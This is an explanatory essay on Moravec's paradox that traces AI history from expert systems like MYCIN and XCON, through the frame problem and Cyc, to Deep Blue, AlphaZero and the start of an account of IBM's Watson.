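# Generality and specialisation in AI: why expert tasks have been easier to automate than common sense

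## The claim and the words it uses

Moravec's paradox is the observation that programs for intellectual work, such as logic, algebra and chess, have been easier to build than machines that see and move as well as a small child. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described two desk-sized computers from his university that played chess at grandmaster level, among the top 100 players in the world, as long as somebody typed in the moves. Roboticists could build only "a complex and unreliable machine" to find ordinary chess pieces on a board and move them.

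Researchers had first met this surprise about twenty years earlier. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs for pure reasoning already worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best programs for controlling a robot took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Moravec attributed the gap to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving but very little time to improve chess playing.

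The versions of the idea that people still repeat come from three books. In "Uncommon Sense", a chapter of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, who worked on the MIT robot, asked why programmers had got machines to do "grown-up things before we could make them do childish things". He noted that a program solved hard problems in mathematical logic in 1956 and another solved college-level calculus in 1961, but no robot could stack children's blocks into simple towers until the 1970s. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was very hard, and perhaps impossible, to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker summed up 35 years of AI research in one lesson: "the hard problems are easy and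 the easy problems are hard".

Pinker's version is the catchiest and the least precise. It does not specify which problems he meant, and Minsky and Moravec meant slightly different ones.

### Three claims under one name

Minsky claimed that programmers automated expertise before common sense because of the knowledge each requires. He pointed out that neither the logic program nor the calculus program contained more than a hundred or so facts, and that most of those facts resembled one another. By contrast, a child building a house of blocks needs to know about shapes, colours, space, time, support and balance, and has to keep track of what she is doing.

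Moravec claimed that programmers automated reasoning before the bodily skills of perception and movement. Ege Erdil, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the name "Moravec's paradox" in this sense. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with marking out each cat in a photograph, which they could not do as well as people until the 2010s.

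The remaining claim is that specialised systems succeeded before general ones. Minsky made this claim too, in Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense*, an essay that looks back on the early decades of AI. He wrote that by 1980 there were thousands of programs, each good at some specialised kind of problem, but none could do what a typical five-year-old can. His example is a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote as a student in the mid-1960s. It turned English puzzles about the ages of Bill, his father and his father's uncle into equations and solved them, which most high-school students struggle to do. But it could do nothing with sentences that had any other kind of meaning.

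The three claims were easy to confuse because, for decades, the successful programs in these stories were narrow, dealt in symbols and had no body, so one example could illustrate all three. Moravec put perception, movement and "related areas of common-sense knowledge" into a single estimate, in which the average computer of 1991 was a million times less capable than a person. Minsky's favourite evidence about common sense came from a robot with a hand and a camera. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, another chapter of *The Society of Mind*, he recalled that the robot needed perception, for example to tell its own hand apart from the blocks. It also needed a rule against taking a block out of the tower it was building to add it to the top, and even a program with perfect eyesight would need that rule.

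Other cases fit one claim but not another. Moravec imagined a medical diagnosis program that prescribes an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. The program has expertise without common sense, but it has no camera or arm, so its mistake is not evidence about perception or movement. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, discusses law, cookery and computer code but has no body, so it fits the claim about reasoning and movement very well and the claim about breadth poorly. Language models did arrive late, which is consistent with specialised machines coming first, but they contradict the stronger claim that machines do well only when they stick to one field. A robot vacuum cleaner is the reverse case, because it finds its way around and under the furniture in real living rooms but only cleans floors. So are the factory robots that were already spray-painting and spot-welding cars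 when Moravec wrote.

Surgery is a difficult case because it requires both years of training and skilled hands. Anyone who thinks expert work will be automated first should expect machines to take over surgery early. Erdil bases his prediction on the manual skill instead, and expects surgeons, plumbers and car mechanics to be automated later than software engineers. He does not extend this prediction to everyone who works in person, noting that teachers and pharmacists don't need complex perception or dexterity.

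So it matters which claim is meant. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, complains in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Part of the difficulty is that a test of one claim may not bear on the other two.

### Definitions, and three jobs that strain them

An *expert task* is one that most people can do only after long training, such as diagnosing an illness, playing chess at master level or proving a theorem. The definition depends on training, not on prestige or how much effort the task seems to take. It applies to tasks rather than occupations, because a nurse's job includes expert tasks like working out a drug dose for a small child as well as ordinary ones like fetching a blanket for someone who is shivering. Whether translation is an expert task depends on the quality required. A bilingual ten-year-old can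 interpret for her grandmother at the pharmacy, but a contract needs a trained translator. Driving is not an expert task, because most people who take lessons can do it within months.

*Common sense* is what almost every adult knows and infers about everyday objects, people and events without formal teaching. Driving is mostly not common sense either, since learners take lessons and sit a test. A large part of human work is likewise neither expert nor common sense, and the slogans don't cover it. Driving does require some common sense, though. An instructor has to teach a learner who has right of way, but not that a child may be running after a ball that rolls into the street. Translation requires it too. German uses one verb for an electrician who is working and another for a telephone that is working, and a person picks the right one because she knows that telephones don't have jobs. Software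 can often pick it too, from which words tend to appear near each other, though it is debatable whether that should count as common sense. On a hospital ward, common sense includes guessing that a patient who has left his lunch and turned to the wall may not want visitors.

A *specialised system*, or narrow system, is built or trained for one task or one bounded field and is useless outside it. A *general model* is a single trained model that performs many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Software that drives a car is specialised, even though driving involves many skills. A program that only translates is also specialised, even though the texts may be about any subject. A language model that translates and does many other tasks is general. It may well draft a nurse's handover notes, but it cannot turn a patient over in bed. "General" therefore always means general across some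 range of tasks, which for language models has mostly been tasks done with text and images.

People wrote the rules of the early programs by hand, but a *neural network* is trained. It is a large set of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, engineers run examples through it, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many millions of times. A *language model* is a neural network first trained to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. It produces whole answers by repeating that prediction. *Reinforcement learning* uses a score in place of the desired output. The system tries different actions, and those that led to a high score become more likely next time. Moravec sketched the idea in 1991 with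 a household robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef in a cramped kitchen. Each collision sets off a "pain" signal, which lowers the weights of the choices the robot has just made, until it chops with the other hand.

A *closed domain* is a field whose objects, permitted actions and goal somebody could list in full beforehand. Chess is the standard example. In an *open domain*, such as a family home, nobody can list the relevant facts and situations in advance. Driving is open because no list covers everything that may turn up on a road, even though the law lays down the permitted manoeuvres and the goal is an address. Putting the same car on a fenced track with fixed stops would make the domain nearly closed. Engineers can sometimes close a domain in this way, by changing the surroundings rather than the machine, which is roughly what a car factory does for a welding robot.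 Translation is open, despite its dictionaries and grammars, because texts can be about anything. Nursing is open apart from some tasks, such as calculating doses.

Whether a task is closed is separate from whether it requires expertise. Noughts and crosses is closed, but any child can play it, while running a criminal defence is open and takes years to learn. The famous early successes (chess, calculus, logic, geometry) were both closed and expert. Minsky said of the geometry program that the job was easy because geometry rests on a few very simple assumptions. If that is why machines could do these tasks, the long training humans need for them was irrelevant, and the contrast between experts and children is partly an accident of which expert tasks researchers picked.

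### How common is common sense?

The phrase "almost every adult" in the definition of common sense is an empirical claim, and Whiting and Watts (2024), two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, checked it in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. They collected 4,407 claims that someone had treated as evident or at least plausible. The claims came from databases of everyday facts built for AI research, people they asked directly, proverbs, news articles and political campaign emails. Whiting and Watts recruited 2,046 people online, gave each of them 50 random claims, and asked whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

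The score for a claim combines both answers. If a share *p* of the raters agree, the consensus is *c* = 2|*p* − ½|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when all raters agree or all disagree. Awareness, *a*, is the share of raters who correctly predict the majority's view. The claim's "commonsensicality" is the geometric mean, √(*ca*), so a low value for either one lowers the score. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) work through an example in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, a follow-up on the same data. Of 22 people who saw "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed, which makes the consensus 0.73, and 21 expected most others to agree, which makes the awareness 0.95 and the score 0.83. The saying that eighty percent of success is showing up scored much lower, since only 12 of 21 people agreed with it, a consensus of about 0.14.

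Whiting and Watts then asked how many beliefs groups of different sizes share. No participant could rate all 4,407 claims, so the researchers trained a statistical model on the real answers to fill in the missing ones. They then searched a sample of 50 claims for groups whose members all gave the same answers. In the seminar slides *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Liu (2024) reads from the paper's graph that about 8% of people share a quarter of the claims and almost nobody shares half.

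That result is less damaging to the idea of common sense than it sounds, because the measure is strict. People can agree widely on single claims and still agree very little on whole sets of them. If each person gave the majority's answer nine times out of ten, independently from claim to claim, only about 7% of people would give it on all of 25 chosen claims (0.9 to the power of 25).

In the follow-up, statements of fact scored on average 9.4 points out of 100 higher than opinions, and claims about the physical world scored higher than claims about society. People tend to agree that a grain of sand is very small but disagree about proverbs. Differences between social groups explain little of this disagreement. Whiting said, in an article republished by Knowledge at Wharton, that age, education and political leaning had no significant influence on a person's score, but that people who were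 better at understanding others' thoughts tended to score higher.

This is fairly reassuring for Minsky's blocks and Moravec's kitchen, because the knowledge they involve (things fall, wet floors are slippery, a full cup spills) is of the kind that people share most. It is less reassuring for any test of machines that mixes such knowledge with manners, morals and sayings, where a machine can give a "wrong" answer that a large share of people would also give. Even for the collection as a whole, human ratings are an unsteady standard. When Nguyen and colleagues split the participants at random into two halves and scored every claim separately with each half, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60. Some of the disagreement must be noise, as each half had only about a dozen raters per claim.

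### What kind of evidence could settle it

The history of individual systems, from medical advice programs to chess and Go computers, can show what came first and how each system failed, but not whether those tasks were typical. To find out whether specialising still has an advantage, researchers have to give a general model and a specialised one the same task. Tests of common sense in language models provide evidence on whether the gap that Minsky saw in 1980 still exists, and trials of robots in unfamiliar homes measure how often a machine finishes an ordinary chore.

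None of this tests Pinker's slogan in its full generality. A full test would take a large number of tasks, picked without regard to the slogan, and check whether difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines in either direction. Explanations of the pattern have to account for the vacuum cleaner and the language model as well as the chess computer. They also have to yield a forecast, and the sharpest one available is whether machines will take over scientific research before they can do housework. Research is expert work in an open domain, and some of it requires manual skill.

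## The record of expert systems and the common sense they lacked

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to individual cases in one field. Its two main parts are a *knowledge base*, which holds facts and if-then rules about the field, and an *inference engine*, the general machinery that applies them to a case. Programmers got the rules by interviewing specialists, and from about 1975 they called this work "knowledge engineering". By Minsky's account, thousands of narrow programs already existed in 1980, and expert systems are the best documented of them.

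### From chemistry to medicine

In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started work at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of unknown organic compounds from the output of a mass spectrometer. This instrument fires electrons at a sample and records the fragments. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book about a later Stanford program, describes DENDRAL as the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods.

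The same atoms can often be arranged in a very large number of ways. Twenty carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms, for instance, can form 366,319 different structures. DENDRAL dealt with this in three stages, called plan, generate and test. It first used chemists' rules to infer from the fragments which groups of atoms the molecule had to contain and which it could not. It then listed the structures that met those constraints. Finally, it predicted what fragments each structure would produce and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the real data.

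MYCIN, which a Stanford group began in the early 1970s, advised doctors on choosing antibiotics. The group first wanted a program that would warn doctors about inappropriate prescriptions, but soon realised that this would also need expert knowledge of prescribing. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, wrote a working prototype early on so that the two physicians supplying the rules could see the consequences of what they had said at each meeting. Van Melle (1978) explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that a specialist ordinarily stated a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer translated it into code. The collection grew to about 500 rules. Some specialists felt that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent.

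### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

One of van Melle's examples is a rule for identifying bacteria. If the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the purple dye in a standard laboratory test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN applied such rules by *backward chaining*, which means working back from the question to the data. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule that could help identify it. The *Bacteroides* rule required the organism's shape, so MYCIN made finding the shape a new goal and looked for rules that would determine it. If none did, it asked the doctor. If the doctor didn't know either, it skipped the *Bacteroides* rule and tried the next one. In van Melle's sample consultation, for a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood, the program asked about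 fifty questions, named four likely organisms, and recommended one antibiotic that covered all four, with a dose based on his weight.

DENDRAL's rules were all-or-nothing, but the physicians kept using words like "suggests", so MYCIN attached a *certainty factor* to each conclusion, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, works through a rule with a strength of 0.8 and three conditions, whose certainty factors are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The program takes the lowest, 0.6, as its confidence in the conditions together and multiplies it by the strength of the rule to get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition scores 0.2 or less, the rule does not apply.

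When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *X* and *Y*, the combined certainty is *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*). Rules with strengths 0.6 and 0.5 therefore give 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The second rule adds half of the 0.4 that remained between the first rule's strength and full certainty. The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) is also 0.8.

This arithmetic is not probability theory, and it had known faults. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, points out that enough rules in agreement will push the total close to 1, however weak each one is. In the original version, a single contrary rule could also cancel any amount of support. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, but one contrary rule at 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, and the program would drop it for falling below 0.2. Van Melle changed the formula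 for conflicting evidence in about 1977. The group considered sounder alternatives but never adopted them, partly for lack of time and largely because MYCIN's advice was already good.

### How good the advice was

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked the cases from a county hospital's records, making sure they included bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. For each case the researchers collected ten prescriptions. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the others came from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student. The human prescribers could use textbooks and take as long as they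 liked.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, averaging 55.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable infection, while two faculty members missed one each.

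The result is stronger evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it outperformed them all. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, compared with 50 for the best faculty member, and Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small sample. The judges also disagreed a good deal. In one of the three cases where MYCIN's prescription did not get majority approval, four of the eight judges would have prescribed exactly the same treatment.

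The evaluation also covered only the part of a doctor's work that starts once the facts are on paper, a limit that matters more for comparing expertise with common sense. Doctors had already examined the ten patients, noticed what was odd about them and ordered tests, and somebody had summarised the findings in writing. MYCIN and the human prescribers worked from the same summaries, so the comparison between them was fair.

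Doctors never used MYCIN on hospital wards. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, records that the group had meant to test the system there but never did, and that it retired MYCIN's medical knowledge base in 1978.

### A system that went to work

The expert system XCON went into daily use at Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold its VAX computers to order from a large catalogue of processors, disk drives, cabinets and cables. Digital's staff had to check that each order was complete and work out how the parts would fit together, and when they missed a part, the company had to supply it for free. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON in the late 1970s to do this work, and Digital started using it in 1980. The program added whatever was missing from an order and laid out where each component should go. By 1986 it had processed about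 80,000 orders. Digital estimated that XCON saved it about $25 million a year in the mid-1980s, and later that XCON and its sister programs together saved more than $40 million a year.

XCON saved Digital money, but it needed constant maintenance. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year as Digital brought out new products. That is about a dozen rules every working day, and each change might interfere with other rules. A human configurer can read the announcement of a new disk drive and carry on, but XCON needed a programmer to update its rules. This is a mild version of the problem that troubled MYCIN's critics, and it arose even though a catalogue describes XCON's field almost completely.

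MYCIN and XCON show that a few hundred or a few thousand rules can capture some skills that people take years to acquire, but not how much expert work can be captured this way, because the builders chose problems that suited the method. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges this and lists the features of a suitable problem. The answers should come from a list fixed in advance (MYCIN's had 120 organisms). The program should be able to work from a snapshot of the data, without following a situation as it develops. An expert should need some time to solve the problem, but not dozens of hours. The problem should also belong to a "closed world" with a reasonably small vocabulary. Choosing an antibiotic meets these conditions fairly well, while defending someone in a criminal trial meets almost none of them.

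### The cholera case

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who worked at Stanford, called expert systems "brittle" in his lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limits.

His example was a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. Given this information, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss from diarrhoea long before the two weeks were up, so a doctor would treat the fluid loss first.

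MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. The program used the facts of a case to recommend a treatment without predicting what would happen to the patient. So, as McCarthy noted in the *Common Sense Knowledge* part of the lecture, nobody could ask it what might go wrong with a course of penicillin, or when the patient would be fit to go home. It also couldn't represent two things happening at once, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid. He suggested that a more advanced version might need to know that a patient won't take foul-tasting medicine unless he is convinced he needs it.

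The case is somewhat unfair to MYCIN, because cholera was outside its field of blood infections and meningitis, and McCarthy assumed that any real doctor would notice the gap. Some of the missing knowledge was also medical rather than common sense. Most adults don't know how cholera kills, but they know that a cure is useless if the patient dies before it works, and that people should say so when a problem is beyond their knowledge.

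MYCIN could at least reject words outside its vocabulary. Researchers identified the cause of Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and when a user typed in a new bacterium of this kind, the program replied "unrecognized response", which was annoying but safe. Cholera was more dangerous because the input fitted the program's vocabulary but the case was outside its competence, so the user got a confident answer.

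McCarthy accepted that some programs can work without common sense. In the discussion after the lecture, printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, a questioner proposed that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the doctor and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied that the doctor was supposed to supply it, that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own, and that chess programs managed without it.

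Narayanan takes the argument further in AI as Normal Technology. He argues that if reasoning about open-ended problems depends on common sense, which machines lacked, then reasoning was never easy for machines. They had only done the part that works in closed and very narrow fields. The cholera case fits this reading well, because MYCIN's inferences were sound as far as they went but still led to advice that no competent doctor would follow.

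### What stays the same when a mug moves

Common sense turned out to be hard to write down, even for simple situations, so the obvious remedy of giving the program the missing facts was difficult to carry out.

Suppose a household robot has the rule that if it moves an object to a place, the object is then in that place. The robot moves a mug from the table to the sink. It can deduce from the rule that the mug is in the sink, but not that the kitchen light is still on, the back door still shut or the cat still asleep, because the rule does not cover them. The programmer could add a statement for each, such as "moving a mug does not open doors". But with 20 actions and 100 facts, this could require up to 2,000 statements, nearly all of them for facts that the action does not change. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the *frame problem*.

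People seem to assume by default that things stay as they were unless there is a reason to think otherwise. A rule that moving a mug to the sink changes nothing else would be wrong, because the spoon and the cold coffee in the mug move too. Ordinary logic does not allow for defaults, because a new fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion, as it routinely does in everyday reasoning. In McCarthy's example, you know that he has a car, so you plan to ask him for a lift. You drop the plan when you hear that the car is being repaired, and return to it when you hear that the car will be ready in half an hour.

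McCarthy's solution, which he called *circumscription*, lets a program assume that exceptions are as few as its facts allow. A program told that birds fly will assume that a given bird flies until it is told that the bird is a penguin. He used a birdcage to show how much ordinary conversation depends on such assumptions. If you order a cage and the builder leaves off the top, you can refuse to pay, because your bird might escape. If he puts a top on and you complain that your penguin didn't need one, a judge will side with him, because you should have told him the bird was a penguin.

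By the early 1990s, logicians including Raymond Reiter had workable solutions to the technical frame problem. These solutions required someone to list the possible actions and their effects, and no such list exists for an everyday setting like a real kitchen.

Expert-system rules were poorly suited to common-sense knowledge in any case. McCarthy gave the example that things often make a noise when they collide. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise or explain why there wasn't one, and can also work out that a burglar who steps on the gravel will make the dog bark. An if-then rule ties the fact to just one of these uses, which was enough for MYCIN because it had only one use for each of its facts.

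### Writing common sense down

McCarthy had proposed another approach long before, in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper he wrote in 1958 and published in 1959. His imaginary program, the Advice Taker, would hold general facts as sentences in logic, separate from any particular use, and people would improve it by telling it more facts instead of reprogramming it. In the paper's example of getting to the airport, the program would be given statements such as "I am at my desk", "my desk is at home" and "my car is at home", and would deduce that it should walk to the car and then drive.

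In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a very large project to enter by hand the everyday knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out because their readers already have it, such as the fact that people who die stay dead. He and Feigenbaum argued in 1987 that expert systems were brittle because, unlike people, they had no general knowledge to fall back on when their specialised rules did not cover a case. They expected the slow manual work to last about a decade. By the mid-1990s, they predicted, the system would have enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading, and it would later make discoveries of its own.

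Reading never took over from hand entry as the way Cyc gained knowledge. Yuxi Liu, who published a long history of the project in 2025, estimates that Cyc grew to about 30 million statements and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. It did have customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to let medical researchers query patient databases in ordinary English. But Liu judges the project a failure as a route to general intelligence.

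In 2023, the year he died, Lenat argued in a paper with the psychologist Gary Marcus that Cyc could reason through many steps and show exactly which facts each step used, which language models could not do reliably. They proposed combining the two kinds of system. The claim about Cyc's reasoning is hard to assess because its developers published few results on tests that outsiders could repeat.

Cyc is still the most thorough test of the idea that common sense is a large but finite stock of facts that people can type in. MYCIN matched specialists on its task with about 500 rules, while Cyc, with tens of thousands of times as many statements, never reached the goal its founders had set. Some of that gap may be due to the logic and methods Lenat chose. Part of it is probably because people use much of their common-sense knowledge without being able to state it.

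## The record in chess, Go and quiz questions

A chess program needs almost none of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's builders tried to write down. Chess is hard because a game can continue in so many ways, and programmers spent decades looking for methods to cope with this.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

IBM engineers built the chess computer Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won his first six-game match against it 4–2 in 1996 and lost the second 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997.

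Like other strong chess programs of the time, Deep Blue searched a *game tree*. The tree starts from the position on the board. Each legal move leads to a new position, and each of the opponent's replies leads to another. Programmers count depth in half-moves, where a half-move is one turn by one player. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so there are about 1,225 possible positions after two half-moves and 1.5 million after four.

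No computer can follow the whole tree to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and applies an *evaluation function*, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead. The formula measures features such as the pieces left on each side, the safety of the kings and the arrangement of the pawns, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Deep Blue's designers took many of these features from human chess. In their slides for Hot Chips, a processor design conference, they aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books, plus extra terms for every known weakness of computers. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project, the team wrote a stronger evaluation function and hired more grandmasters as advisers after the 1996 defeat.

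After scoring the positions at the bottom of the tree, the program works back to the top. It assumes that it will choose the highest-scoring move on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest-scoring one on theirs. This procedure is called *minimax*.

*Alpha-beta pruning* gives the same answer as minimax with much less work. Suppose the program finds that move A leaves it one pawn ahead against the best reply. It then starts on move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it three pawns behind. The opponent can always choose that reply, so B cannot be better than three pawns down. The program can therefore drop B without examining the other 34 or so replies.

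A full search eight half-moves deep has to score 35⁸ positions, or about 2.3 trillion. At 200 million positions a second, the average speed given in the Hot Chips slides, that would take about three hours. Ideal pruning cuts the number to around 35⁴, or 1.5 million, which takes less than a hundredth of a second. (The exact minimum is nearly twice that, which makes no practical difference.) A program with ideal pruning can therefore look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

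Pruning is ideal only if the program examines the best moves first, and there is no way to tell in advance which those are. Programmers therefore use rules of thumb to estimate the best order, such as trying captures early. Deep Blue had about three minutes per move, enough for 36 billion positions at that speed. Searching twelve half-moves ahead would take about 2 billion with ideal pruning, so Deep Blue could search that far even if its pruning was well short of ideal.

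Deep Blue's speed came from special hardware, a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 16 chess chips in each node. Each chip generated moves and evaluated positions directly in its circuits. Deep Blue's designers later put its average speed during the 1997 match at 126 million positions a second, which would lengthen the three hours to five.

The match was close. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, the next three were draws, and he lost the last in 19 moves. After the second game he suspected that a grandmaster had helped the machine, because it had passed up a chance to win pawns in favour of a quieter and stronger move. He had also resigned that game in a position that later analysis suggested he could have drawn. Six games between near-equals can't establish which is the better player. Later results are much more convincing. In 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat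 the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and today a chess program on a phone can beat any human player.

Deep Blue was specialised in the strictest sense, since even its chips were useless for anything but chess. It also had no arm, so IBM's engineers took turns sitting opposite Kasparov and moving the pieces for it. Similarly, somebody had to type in the moves for the chess computers that Moravec described in 1991.

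### Go and the problem of judging a position

Go players take turns placing stones on a board with 19 × 19 points, trying to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves in a position, so a machine as fast as Deep Blue would take about 2,400 years to search every sequence of eight half-moves. Ideal pruning would cut that to about 20 seconds, so the number of moves was only part of the difficulty.

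The greater obstacle was the evaluation function, which estimates who is winning. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough estimate. In Go, all stones are alike, and the strength of a group may depend on stones at the far side of the board. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, notes that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn to judge positions for themselves.

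AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, was the first program to do this well enough to beat top professionals. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two kinds of neural network. A *policy network* suggests promising moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250. A *value network* estimates who is winning, so the search can stop early. The designers trained the policy network on games between strong human players, then by having AlphaGo play against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one.

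### Learning from self-play alone

The next programs learned without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) starting from random play. For any position, its single neural network outputs a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of the result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.

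AlphaZero chooses each move with a *Monte Carlo tree search*. During training, it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation follows a path down the game tree, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far and that the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages this value into the scores of the moves that led there. The moves explored most are usually better than those the network initially rated most probable, because the search has looked ahead.

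Those results become the lessons for the next round of training. Suppose the network gave a knight move a probability of 0.10, but the search spent 480 of its 800 simulations on it, a share of 0.60. Suppose also that the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network's probability for the knight move rises towards 0.60 and its value for the position rises towards 1. Formally, it reduces the loss

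*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

where *z* is the actual result, π is the list of shares from the search, θ stands for the network's weights, and the last term is a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. In the example, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better targets to learn from.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second. A person who played one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play as many. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and 64 more to train the network.

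After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. At shogi it beat the champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws. Its win over an earlier DeepMind program at Go was narrower, 60 games to 40. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had too little memory and couldn't save time for difficult moves, because each move had a fixed limit of one minute. DeepMind ran a longer match under fairer conditions and reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had still won, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws.

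AlphaZero searched only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute its strength to a network that directs the search to the most promising moves. They also suggest that averaging may suit a learned evaluation better than minimax does, because a neural network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out in an average, whereas minimax can carry the largest error to the top of the search tree.

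### What was general about AlphaZero

*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. That is true of the method, which used the same learning algorithm and type of network for all three games. The designers changed only one setting between games, the amount of randomness added to make the program try unusual moves, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

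But the designers trained a separate network for each game, and none could play the other two games. The chess network's output covers 4,672 conceivable chess moves, so it cannot output a Go move. The Go network's output covers the 361 points of the board and the option to pass. By the definitions used here, AlphaZero is a general algorithm that produced three specialised systems.

The method also needs some built-in knowledge. The designers gave AlphaZero the complete rules, which its search uses to work out the position after each move it considers and to recognise when a game is over. They also matched the network to the grid of the board and cut off games that went on too long. This is very little knowledge compared with Deep Blue's, but it is available only in a closed domain. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so its search didn't need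 the rules, but it still trained separately for each game.

Even within a closed domain, a program that beats champions can still play badly in some positions. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this with KataGo, a freely available Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, mainly by creating positions where KataGo failed to react when a large ring of its stones was about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help. KataGo's self-play had presumably produced few such positions. This is the kind of brittleness McCarthy complained about, although the positions fall entirely within the rules KataGo was built for.

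### How Watson answered quiz questions

The American quiz show *Jeopardy!* looks much less like a closed domain. Its clues can be about opera, chemistry or breakfast cereal, and they often contain puns. In February 2011, IBM's Watson system played a two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's most successful contestants. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

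David Ferrucci led the IBM team that built Watson. Watson could not use the internet during the match, so the team loaded it beforehand with encyclopaedias, dictionaries, news reports and other texts. It received each clue as text when the other players could read it, then went through four steps.

First it analysed the clue, mainly to find what type of thing the answer should be, such as a city, a president or a kind of cheese. The team found about 2,500 different types in a sample of 20,000 clues, so writing special rules for each was impractical.

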